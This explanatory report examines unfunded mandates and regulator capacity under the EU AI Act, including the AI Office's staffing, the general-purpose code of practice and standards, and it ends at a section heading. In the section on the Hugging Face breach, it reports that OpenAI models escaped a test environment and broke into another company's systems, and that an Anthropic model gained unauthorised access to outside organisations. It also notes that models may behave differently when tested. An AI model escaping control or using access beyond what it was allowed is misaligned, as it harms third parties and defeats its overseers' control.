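# Unfunded Mandates in AI Regulation and the Capacity of Those Who Must Implement Them

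## What an unfunded mandate is, and how AI laws delegate their duties

An unfunded mandate is a legal duty that a lawmaker places on a public body or private party without money to cover its cost. The term comes from the United States, where state and city officials used it to complain about Congress, but the problem can arise wherever one institution writes a law and another has to make it work. It is common in AI regulation. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, and the AI laws of several American states mostly describe duties in general terms, such as managing a system's risks or taking care that it does not discriminate. Standards committees, private assessors, national regulators, hospitals and AI companies then have to decide what those duties require of a particular product and check whether anyone has met them.

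A delegated obligation is a legal duty for which someone other than the lawmaker must set the technical content or check compliance. Whether it does any good depends heavily on capacity, meaning the money, staff, technical skill, legal powers and access to information that the job requires. With too little capacity, it can become a hollow obligation, a duty that is in force on paper but where nobody can tell, or nobody checks, whether anyone complies.

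### The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995

Before the 1970s, the federal government generally paid states to do what it wanted, through grants they were free to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2021) traces the term "unfunded mandate" to the 1970s and 1980s, when federal law came to rely more on orders backed by penalties, the threat of lost funds, and preemption, which bars states from acting in a field. State and local officials called the new rules unfunded mandates. Business groups applied the idea to federal regulation of companies, and both groups supported the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, which Congress passed in 1995. Opponents reasonably argued that a mandate may be necessary where voluntary action has failed, and this argument applies to AI law as well.

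A federal mandate is a provision that would impose an enforceable duty on state, local or tribal governments or on the private sector, or that would cut the money Congress had authorised for an existing one. Conditions on a federal grant mostly do not count, because a state can turn the grant down. A mandate is unfunded unless the bill covers its estimated direct costs in full. A bill that relies on later appropriations must also provide for the possibility that the money does not arrive, in which case Congress has to scale the duty back, abolish it or vote again to keep it without funds.

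The Act works mainly by having the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate the direct cost of mandates in bills that committees report. The original cost thresholds were $50 million in any one year for governments and $100 million for the private sector; inflation had raised them to $103 million and $206 million by 2025, according to CBO (2025). If a mandate's cost to governments exceeds their threshold, any member can raise a point of order, a procedural objection that stops the chamber from taking up the bill unless a majority votes to go ahead. Costs to private firms are estimated but do not allow this objection. Federal agencies must write a similar cost statement for large rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2023) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in 2011 that rules seldom triggered this requirement.

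The Act has been a weak barrier to unfunded mandates. Between 1996 and 2020, CBO sent Congress 14,381 statements on costs to governments, of which 127 identified a mandate above the threshold. House members raised 63 points of order and won one; senators raised four and won two. All three successful objections were to proposals to raise the minimum wage, which Congress raised anyway in 1996 and 2007. Congress also enacted Public Law 119-21, the large budget law of 2025, although CBO judged that it exceeded both thresholds. Defenders answer that the Act has its effect earlier, when sponsors rewrite a bill to keep the estimate down. The Congressional Research Service cites documented cases of this, so the real effect is probably larger than three wins in 67 attempts suggests. Still, the Act informs Congress about costs and does not prevent it from imposing unfunded duties. In January 2026,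 a House committee reported a bill to extend the rules, the *Unfunded Mandates Accountability and Transparency Act of 2025*.

For AI, the exclusions in the U.S. Congress' *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995* (1995) matter more than its thresholds. The Act does not apply to provisions that enforce statutory rights against discrimination or that are necessary for national security. A federal requirement that cities audit their hiring software for racial bias could therefore be exempt, whatever it cost. A rule on AI in hospitals would probably be exempt too if it were a condition for joining a voluntary federal health programme. The Act also binds only the federal government. It includes the Senate's opinion that states should stop imposing unfunded duties on local authorities, but that opinion is nonbinding. Yet most American AI law comes from the states. Rubenstein (2025), in *Federalism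 & Algorithms*, found that the Congress of 2023–24 considered dozens of AI bills and enacted none to regulate AI in the private market, while many states passed laws of their own.

### What the AI Act asks of member states

Article 70 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires every member state to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale. Each must also name at least one notifying authority, which under Article 28 assesses, designates and monitors the private bodies that check products beforehand. The member state must give these authorities "adequate technical, financial and human resources", including enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks, among other subjects. It must reassess those needs every year. Every two years, starting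 in August 2025, it must also report to the Commission on its authorities' money and staff and whether they are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, for discussion and possible recommendations.

The article provides no money and sets no minimum headcount, and a government that honestly reports a shortfall in resources faces no penalty. Simone Mohrs and Kai Zenner, in a 2024 overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu, listed more than fifty enforcement tasks for member states, from registering incident reports to inspecting real-world trials unannounced. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 paper on the supervised test environments that the Act requires, calls the allocation of regulatory resources a design choice. That is accurate, but it creates a problem because each of the 27 governments can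 interpret "adequate" differently.

By the American definition, the duty that Article 70 of the AI Act places on member states to resource their regulators comes close to an unfunded mandate. The member states' governments voted on the Act in the Council of the EU, so it was not imposed on them in quite the way Congress imposes a duty on Ohio. But the minister who negotiates in Brussels is not necessarily the one who sets the regulator's budget, and the regulator had no vote. The American statute on unfunded mandates requires an estimate of what a duty will cost but lets Congress disregard it, whereas Article 70 requires adequate resources and lets whoever pays decide the amount.

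### Why lawmakers delegate, and to whom

Legislatures have good reasons to delegate. AI changes faster than statutes do, and Rubenstein describes the resulting dilemma, in which a legislature that acts too soon may lose the benefits and one that acts too late may be unable to repair the harm. One way out is to write the law in general terms and add the details later. The AI Act, for instance, empowers the Commission to update its procedures for conformity assessment, the check before sale that a product meets legal requirements, as the technology changes. A parliament that wrote error rates for every kind of credit-scoring model into the statute would probably get some of them wrong and then have trouble changing them.

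Legislators also know less about AI than the people who build it. Delegating the details to specialists helps, but regulators often lack the knowledge too. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that authorities' lack of expertise relative to companies hampers both rule-writing and daily enforcement, and that the EU and its member states are competing for the same scarce experts.

Lawmakers also delegate for political reasons. People who disagree can all vote for words like "appropriate" and "adequate", and the dispute then moves to a committee that fewer of them watch. Delegation also takes the cost off the lawmaker's own budget, which was the original objection of the American states and cities.

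Whoever receives the duty belongs to one of five kinds of implementer.

| Implementer | What the law leaves to it | Example from the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-writer | Turning a general requirement into a technical test | A European standards body that drafts a harmonised standard |
| Outside assessor | Checking a product before sale | A notified body, usually a private company |
| Regulator | Checking after sale, ordering corrections, fining | A national market surveillance authority |
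| Deployer | Using the system properly and reporting problems | An employer, bank, school or hospital |
| Regulated firm | Judging and documenting its own compliance | A provider that assesses its own system |

Taxpayers usually fund the regulator, the provider pays the notified body that examines its product, and deployers and regulated firms cover their own costs. One office can also hold two of these roles. The market surveillance authority, for example, acts as the notified body when police or immigration authorities are to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment.

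### The AI Act's structure

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, lists four classes: unacceptable risk, which is prohibited; high risk, which carries the heaviest duties; transparency risk; and minimal risk. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Models that pose systemic risk have extra requirements. Most duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider, the party that develops it and puts it on the market. Deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work, have fewer.

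An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement, migration, justice, and essential services such as credit. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, and AI that serves as a safety part of a product under those laws is also high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for Annex III systems to December 2027 and those for Annex I systems to August 2028.

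| What is on the market | Who checks before sale | Who checks afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk biometric system | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body | National market surveillance authority |
| Any other Annex III system | The provider | National market surveillance authority |
| AI in an Annex I product | Whoever the product's own law names, often a notified body | National market surveillance authority |
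| General-purpose AI model | The provider | The Commission's AI Office |

The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI embedded in very large online platforms and search engines.

For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, only the provider checks the system before sale, a procedure the law calls internal control. Under Annex VI, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the system meets the requirements. The Commission may extend outside assessment to these uses, but Article 43, in the Commission's text, requires it to consider the "availability of adequate capacities and resources among notified bodies" first.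 The drafters evidently expected a shortage of assessors and made it a reason not to require outside assessment.

### Five questions for a delegated duty

Five questions separate a duty that has some grip from a hollow one.

1. Is there a checkable criterion, so that two competent people looking at the same system would usually agree on whether it complies?
2. Does the law name someone to apply that criterion?
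3. Does that person or body have the money, staff, skill and access to apply it?
4. Does anyone outside the obliged party look?
5. Has a failure to comply ever had a consequence?

A law can be clear about who must act but vague about what counts as compliance. The AI Act's duty on AI literacy, meaning staff knowledge of the tools they use, is one example. Since July 2026, providers and deployers have had to take measures to support AI literacy, but the amended article states that they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. With almost no criterion for compliance, a firm that has held one training session would be hard to fault.

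*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores a country's AI policy partly on institutional capacity, with separate criteria for whether a body has a clearly defined mandate and whether it has adequate funding, staff and expertise. Policies that acknowledge a need for resources but make no concrete commitment score low. Article 70 goes further by creating a legal duty to provide resources, but it doesn't commit any particular sum either.

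Formal legal powers are a poor guide to the third and fifth questions. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a study of misinformation laws around the world, concluded that such powers do not by themselves indicate enforcement capacity, and proposed recording dedicated units, staffing, funding, caseloads and published outcomes instead. In South Korea, apprehensions rose in 2024 as the police set up a dedicated task force. This fits the expectation that dedicated units increase enforcement, but one case is weak evidence. The study also cautions that enforcement records may cluster in places with better administration and reporting, so a lack of records can mean either that nobody enforced the law or that nobody recorded the enforcement.

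The third question can arguably be relaxed when several authorities share a job. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) found that the AI Act's accountability mechanisms face an implementation gap, but rated the Act's institutional resilience adequate because other national authorities may compensate if one fails. That is plausible for a recruitment tool sold in a dozen countries. But only the home regulator oversees a system that a single city's welfare office built for itself, and if that regulator is short of staff, another is unlikely to step in.

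### How capacity sets the chance of a check

An invented example shows how much turns on staffing. Suppose a country gives ten inspectors the job of supervising 4,000 firms, and a proper inspection takes five staff-weeks, enough to obtain the documents, test the system, hear the firm and write a decision. An inspector works about 44 weeks a year, so the team has 440 staff-weeks and can carry out 88 inspections. The yearly chance of inspection for any one firm is

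p = (inspectors × weeks worked) ÷ (weeks per inspection × firms) = (10 × 44) ÷ (5 × 4,000) = 0.022,

or 2.2%. An average firm would see an inspector once in 45 years. If the regulator picks firms at random each year, the chance of at least one visit in a decade is 1 − 0.978¹⁰, about 20%, so four firms in five would go ten years without one. Even this is generous, because it leaves no time for complaints, guidance or reports to Brussels. If those take half the week, the yearly chance falls to 1.1%.

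Suppose that compliance costs a firm €60,000 a year and that the fine for a violation is €500,000. With a 2.2% chance of inspection, the expected fine is 0.022 × €500,000, or €11,000, so a firm that considered only money would not comply. To close the gap, the legislature could raise the fine to about €2.7 million or raise the chance of inspection to 12%, which would require 480 inspections a year and about 55 inspectors. The inspectors' skill matters too, because if they miss half of the violations at the firms they inspect, the expected fine drops from €11,000 to €5,500.

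Few firms are that calculating. Customers ask questions, lawyers worry, and staff often want to do the job properly, so a 2% inspection rate does not mean 2% compliance. The regulator could also concentrate on the 400 riskiest firms, which would raise their yearly chance of inspection to 22% but leave the other 3,600 uninspected. Or it could replace full inspections with half-week document reviews, which would reach 22% of all firms but in less depth. Both options are sensible, but they depend on things the regulator may not have. Targeting requires a register of who uses what, and document reviews are worth little without a standard to check the documents against, which the rule-writer would have to set.

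### Hollow, postponed, repealed or evaded

A hollow duty stays on the books, and the public may reasonably believe that it protects them. People often also call a duty hollow when it has been postponed or repealed, but those are different cases. A postponed duty has no force yet. The EU's high-risk rules have been postponed, and the Omnibus gives the lateness of standards and of national authorities as the reason. Whatever one thinks of the delay, it spared firms and regulators from starting without the means to comply or to check compliance. Repeal is more transparent still, because the lawmaker withdraws the duty and answers for it, as President Trump did in January 2025 when he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI.

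Evasion is harder to separate from hollowness. A firm evades a duty by arranging matters so that the duty seems not to apply, which it can do only where the duty's scope is fairly clear. The AI Act defines such a scope for high-risk systems, but a provider whose system falls in an Annex III area may conclude that the system poses no significant risk and so is exempt from the high-risk rules. The provider must document that assessment and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning. An authority with time to read the files could catch a false assessment, but it could not tell honest exemptions from dishonest ones by looking at the register alone.

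## The EU AI Office and the code of practice for general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models ought to be an easy case for a delegated duty, because only a few companies build the most capable ones and a single regulator, the AI Office, supervises them all. The European Commission set up the office in 2024, and it has had enforcement powers over these companies since 2 August 2026. The duty itself is short. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risk, and almost all the detail comes from a voluntary code of practice that independent experts wrote.

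### From Article 55 to a company's risk file

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. Article 55 also requires the provider to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

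An engineer couldn't work from Article 55 alone, because it doesn't specify how good a test has to be or how much risk may remain when the model goes on sale. Two competent reviewers could read the same results and disagree about whether the provider complied. EU product law normally leaves such details to a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. No such standard existed for general-purpose models, so Article 56 provided for codes of practice in the meantime.

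The AI Office began the drafting process in September 2024 and appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Around a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups took part, and the model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, complained in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) that only a small team in the Office was working on the code and that other guidance was also running late. The chairs finished on 10 July 2025, missing the Act's deadline of 2 May and leaving about three weeks before the providers' duties began. The Commission and the AI Board judged the code adequate on 1 August.

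By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Most were smaller firms with no model in the systemic-risk class, so only the chapters on transparency and copyright applied to them. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No Chinese developer signed. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties as those that do, but must show the Commission in some other way that they meet them.

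The safety chapter translates Article 55 into documents that signatories must produce by set deadlines. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must examine four risks, and look for others: loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories record the results in three kinds of document.

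| Document | What the company puts in it | When the AI Office should have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and security framework | Its method for finding and measuring risks, its thresholds for unacceptable risk, and its planned safeguards | Within five business days of adopting it; the company has four weeks from its notification to do so |
| Model report | Test results for one model, the safeguards in place, and the reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable | By the time the model goes on the market |
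| Serious incident report | What happened, how the model was involved, and the company's response | Within two to 15 days, depending on the harm; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

The code also calls for outside evaluators to test the model, unless the company cannot find qualified ones or can show that the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process.

The code lets the AI Office check quickly whether a company submitted its report on time and covered the four risks. It is much harder to judge whether the report's conclusion is right, because each company sets its own threshold for unacceptable risk. A company could choose a lax threshold, meet it and submit a complete report. The code requires companies to justify their thresholds, so the Office can challenge them, but it would need staff who know enough about subjects such as biological weapons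 to do so successfully.

### The Omnibus and the legal weight of the code

The European Union's Digital Omnibus changed the legal status of codes of practice in July 2026. Under the original Act, the Commission could give a code general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act, a formal decision on which member states vote. The amended Article 56 removes this option. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties on general-purpose models, taking account of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes its conclusion. Recital 41 explains that the change was made because codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

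A presumption of conformity is the benefit that comes with a harmonised standard. Authorities take a product that follows the standard to meet the law unless someone shows otherwise. The original Act already reserved this benefit for standards, so signatories lost nothing they had. The recital does make it harder for a company to claim that following the code puts it beyond challenge. A provider can rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission can still conclude that it followed the code and broke Article 55 anyway. (A recital explains a law and has no binding force of its own, but the operative articles point the same way.)

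The change lets the Commission accept a revised code without waiting for a vote, which is useful when the models change every few months. But it also removes the one procedure that might have extended the code to companies that never signed. With a non-signatory like Meta, the short-staffed Office has to work from the text of Article 55 and judge whatever alternative evidence the company offers, which takes more expert time than checking a file against a common template.

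### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

For the first year of the duties, the AI Office could not compel anyone to show that they had met them. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports that this period ended on 2 August. The powers over models escalate in steps.

1. The Office can request documents and information from a provider. Refusing is enough to bring a fine, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, pointed out.
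2. If the answers do not settle whether the provider complies, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The provider has to give access, which can extend to source code.
3. The Commission can require the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. The Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

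The maximum fine is €15 million only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, it is €600 million. The rules apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

According to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), the Commission has also appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms to advise the Office on matters such as systemic risks and evaluation methods. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a formal alert about a particular model, which can be the basis for an evaluation.

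The articles on general-purpose models give the AI Office no right to enter a company's premises. The Office has that right only for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models, under a separate and newer set of powers.

### Systems transferred from national regulators

The Omnibus moved some AI systems to the AI Office, including those that one company builds on a model from another company in the same group. National authorities keep AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI for critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and banks provide. The transfer also covers AI that counts as a very large online platform or search engine, or is embedded in one. ChatGPT qualifies on two grounds, since OpenAI builds it on its own model and the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine.

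The Office has stronger powers over these systems than over models. Its inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can also order a company to keep data, make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must either agree or explain its refusal within four months.

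The transfer also moves costs to the Commission. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first version of the Omnibus, estimated that the new tasks would require 53 full-time posts. Internal redeployment could cover 15 of them, leaving 38 to find. The tasks included running an EU-level test environment for new AI systems from 2028. The Commission added that member states would save money because they would no longer have to supervise the transferred systems. That is true of the EU as a whole, but the savings stay in national budgets and do not fund the Commission's new posts.

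The adopted law does not specify how much staff or funding the Office should receive. Recital 29 calls on the Commission to give it adequate human, financial and technical resources, including enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise, to enforce the Act "within reasonable timeframes". The new Article 64(3) also uses the word "adequate". Both provisions are without prejudice to the budgetary procedure, and the recital is also without prejudice to the EU's next long-term budget, so the Office's resources will depend on ordinary budget negotiations. Article 70 makes a similar promise to national regulators, with the same weakness.

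The Omnibus does contain one source of money. The Office may recover the full cost of supervision and enforcement, including staff, from a company that fails to comply. Companies also pay directly for any outside assessment their systems need before sale. But the Office has to investigate before it can bill a company, and fines go to the general EU budget. The cost-recovery clause also covers only systems, so the Office receives no money from investigating a frontier model.

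The transferred work is light so far because the high-risk duties have been postponed. Until they start, the Office can enforce the Act's prohibitions, its transparency rules and a few general duties. Its procedures are also unfinished. Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) shows that the rules on access to case files and limitation periods were still in draft on 19 November.

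### How many people the Office has

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from 36 to more than 140, mostly because some count the whole Office and others count a single unit. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the Commission's Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of parliament in 2026 that the Office employed more than 140 people. More than 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The widely repeated figure of 36 comes from press reports such as Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and refers to the unit that evaluates advanced models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites the New York Times of 27 September for a figure of about 40 in the safety unit.

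| Date | Whole AI Office | Staff on the Act or on advanced models | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30, implementing the Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | No separate figure | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | More than 40 in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | No separate figure | 36 in the evaluation unit | Stan |
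| September 2026 | No separate figure | About 40 in the safety unit | New York Times, via Uuk |

The rest of the Office does other work, such as international coordination and the promotion of AI for social purposes. The figure of 36 is probably an older or narrower count of the same unit that was elsewhere put at "more than 40". Growth cannot explain the difference, because the higher figure seems to have come first. By either count, roughly 40 people supervise the most capable models.

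The Office as a whole has grown by more than half since late 2024 but has missed its staffing targets. In autumn 2025 it planned to hire 35 more people by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. Some months later the Commission reported a little over 140. Voss had wanted more than 200 people in the two safety and compliance units alone by the end of 2025.

In the latest demand, eight think tanks that work on AI safety and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 officials by 2030, according to AI Founders' Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). They were asking for more than four times the present team of 36, not for 20 more people in the whole Office, which has 140. The report concluded that firms in Czechia faced little risk of a random audit in the short term. That is probably right, but the reason is that most companies that merely use AI answer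 to national authorities, not that the team is small.

### Why the Office struggles to hire

Pay is the obvious obstacle to recruitment. Transformer found job postings with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. These salaries are good by most standards, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to compete for candidates on salary.

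Hiring at the AI Office takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface pointed out that the pool of European AI specialists is very small, and that many of them leave for the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. In 2025, at least two people moved from the Office to the UK AI Security Institute, which started with more than twice the Office's €46.5 million in funding.

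Senior posts were among the hardest to fill. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticised the Office for having neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after its creation. Both posts were still vacant in autumn 2025, about nine months after applications for the adviser post closed.

More money would not fix all of these hiring problems, because a larger budget does not shorten recruitment procedures or change citizenship rules, and the pay scales apply to the whole Commission. The Office has still attracted some strong people, including researchers from Oxford, Google and the British institute, and it recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. Some experts evidently accept lower pay for the chance to regulate companies that could have hired them, but the Office can't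 count on finding 120 more of them by 2030.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In July 2026, two OpenAI models left a restricted environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had signed the code, which requires signatories to examine four risks, including loss of control and cyberattacks. But the AI Office probably could not have done much about the incident.

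Part of the problem was that the breach happened days before the enforcement powers began. The duties had applied since August 2025, but a company fined for conduct in July 2026 could fairly argue that nobody had the power to impose fines at the time. A fine for what OpenAI did after 2 August, including how it answered questions about July, would be easier to defend.

The Act's scope is a deeper problem, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times said this exclusion puts the breach in a murky area for enforcement. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt about models that escape from testing.

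The Act's wording supports both sides. Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and the code applies throughout a model's life, including before release. That suggests that a provider must manage what happens in its own laboratory. But the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so a company testing a model it has never released may not yet have any duties for it. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a product outside the laboratory, so it is a poor fit for an agent that escapes by accident and attacks a real company.

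The exemption's effect therefore depends largely on which model was involved. One of the two was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. The exemption gives the company little protection if a model is already on sale in the EU, because tests of it no longer count as tests before release. An unreleased model is far harder to regulate, although it may be more dangerous because it is newer and its safeguards may be unfinished. Lawmakers probably wrote the exemption to spare researchers paperwork, but for an unreleased frontier model it removes supervision when the developer knows least about what the model can do.

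Reporting duties are no clearer. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubted that the law required even this report. After a second incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the Office knew of it and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv presented this as a failure to follow the rules, though it acknowledged that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report. The Act's definition of a serious incident was written with AI systems in mind. It lists deaths, damage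 to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. Unlike the voluntary code, it doesn't mention a break-in at another company.

At a summit in Dublin in mid-October, Virkkunen announced that the Office had used its new powers to request information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays the details from Euronews. Anthropic received a request as well as OpenAI because one of its recent models had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during the summer. The Office sent the requests after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing a November press report, adds that the Commission asked how many incidents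 there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The Commission has described only requests for information, the first step in enforcement, although Euronews and Constantin called this an investigation. By late November it had announced no evaluation, order or fine. That is a reasonable pace for a regulator three months into its powers, and information requests were the right tool. An evaluation of the released model would show little about what an earlier or less restricted version did inside a company's test environment in July. To find that out, the Office needs logs and accounts from the engineers, which it has to request because it cannot inspect premises in a case about a model. It also needs staff who can recognise an incomplete answer.

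Voss was less patient, saying in the autumn that enforcement of the Act was not at the level he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast-changing events.

### Whether a small expert team is enough

Forty people may be plenty, given how few companies they supervise. Suppose that 20 companies have models in the systemic-risk class. Forty officials working 44 weeks a year would have 1,760 staff-weeks, or 88 per company, the equivalent of two full-time officials. If each company released four such models a year, the team could spend 22 staff-weeks on each model. The hypothetical national regulator in the previous section, with ten inspectors for 4,000 firms, would inspect the average firm once every 45 years. Companies with systemic-risk models know that the AI Office can examine each of them every year.

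The reply is good as far as reading goes, because a team of this size can study every framework and model report, notice when a company has skipped a risk and send pointed questions. Most of the people who ask for more staff also have a stake in stricter enforcement, among them the safety think tanks and the Future of Life Institute, which publishes Uuk's newsletter. That is a reason for some suspicion about their numbers. None of the published demands, for 160 staff or for 200, includes a calculation of how many people a given task takes.

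But the average does not account for specialization. Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control are separate specialisms, and the unit also needs lawyers and people to handle incident reports. Of 40 staff, perhaps five or six could properly judge a claim about biological risk. They would have to cover all 20 companies, which often release competing models within weeks of each other.

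Checking companies' claims also takes far more work than reading them. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI policy, made this point in an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises. The Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, so the groups want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including test results and the computing power used in training. To verify a test result, an official needs the right version of the model, computing time, suitable tests and enough skill to notice when a model behaves differently because it is being tested. The code's outside evaluators can do part of this, but the company chooses and pays them. The Scientific Panel's 60 members are independent and could help, but they are advisers with other jobs.

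An office that only needs to read reports can therefore stay small, but one that intends to repeat a company's tests needs several specialists for each risk and money to hire outside laboratories when two cases arrive together. In its first three months with full powers, the Office was dealing with the Hugging Face breach, the Anthropic incidents and RubyGems at the same time.

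## Technical standards for high-risk AI in the EU

There are far more high-risk AI systems than frontier models, too many for a single office to read a file on each. They include tools that rank job applicants, score borrowers and help doctors read scans. In most cases outside regulated products, the provider checks its own system before sale, so the AI Act depends on the provider having a clear test to apply. The EU asked a standards committee to write those tests. In July 2026, days before most of the duties were due to begin, the committee had finished only one of the standards the Commission wanted, and the EU postponed the duties.

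### What "appropriate" accuracy leaves open

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and leaves the choice of metric to the provider.

The way a provider measures accuracy can hide important errors. Suppose an employer screens 1,000 job applicants, of whom 100 are suitable. A tool that rejected everyone would be right 900 times, so its accuracy would be 90%. A tool that found 80 of the suitable applicants and wrongly passed 90 of the others would be right 890 times, or 89%, but it would be more useful to the employer. That second tool might have found 48 of 50 suitable men and only 32 of 50 suitable women, a difference the 89% figure would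 hide. The provider therefore has to decide which errors to count, whose applications to test on and whether to report results for each group.

A harmonised standard could settle most of this by fixing the measures for each type of task, the make-up of the test data and when to test again. The European Commission reviews standards against a checklist that it agreed with the standards bodies. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that under this checklist the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices and others should be able to reproduce the tests. This is close to a checkable criterion, as described in the first of the five questions about delegated duties.

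The accuracy standard probably won't set a minimum score. A system that misses a fifth of the people it should identify may be tolerable in recruitment but unacceptable in cancer screening, and no committee could set a figure for every use. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which covers the committee's work, describes the accuracy draft as a set of terms, concepts, requirements and guidance. A related draft explains how to select and interpret tests for systems that process language. Providers would still choose their own thresholds, as signatories of the code of practice do, but regulators could compare figures that different companies had produced in the same way.

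Article 9 leaves a similar gap on risk management. It requires the provider to reduce risks until those that remain are "acceptable", and the draft standard offers methods for deciding whether a set of safeguards achieves this. The standard covers risks to health and safety and also to fundamental rights, which are an unusual subject for engineers who mostly write standards for physical products.

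### How the presumption of conformity works

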